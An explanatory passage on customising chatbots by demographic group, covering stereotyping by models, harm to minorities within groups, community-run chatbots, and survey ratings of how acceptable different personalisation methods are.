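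Stereotyping is the usual objection to customising a model by group. Besides making the model inaccurate, it can override better information that the model already has. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models sometimes replaced the view a prompt asked for with one stereotypically linked to the persona's demographics. If a user has told a chatbot that she is a religious woman who supports abortion rights, a model with this fault may still write as if she opposed them.

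Customising by group can harm the minority within a group, even when the group's overall preferences are known accurately. If a chatbot is informal by default and 70% of a group of 1,000 users prefer formal answers, switching the whole group to formal answers raises the number who get the tone they prefer from 300 to 700. But the 300 who prefer informal answers lose them purely because of the group they belong to. They may find this harder to notice or complain about than a default that applies to everybody, because other users don't see the same answers. A visible tone setting could let all 1,000 users have the tone they prefer.

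Communities with shared norms can customise a chatbot without inferring what members want from their demographics, because the rules can be read directly and members have often chosen to join. A congregation might run a chatbot that follows its teaching, and a school might agree on how a chatbot should help with homework. But leaders may write rules that many members dislike. Pupils can't easily leave a school, and people born into a religious community may not feel free to leave. Such a chatbot therefore represents the institution more reliably than it represents each member.

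Customisation also uses personal information, so it matters whether people accept it. After the PRISM-X conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising a chatbot for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The average scores out of 100 were roughly:

| What the chatbot learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
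| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the top two methods active, because the user deliberately supplies a preference, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Using demographics was more acceptable than the passive average, which cameras and psychological profiling pull down. It still scored about 15 points below written instructions, with the lowest marks for control.

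The question was about a chatbot that receives basic facts such as age, gender or education, not one that works out a user's religion or ethnicity from their messages without telling them. People willing to give their age might object to that, and they couldn't correct a wrong guess.
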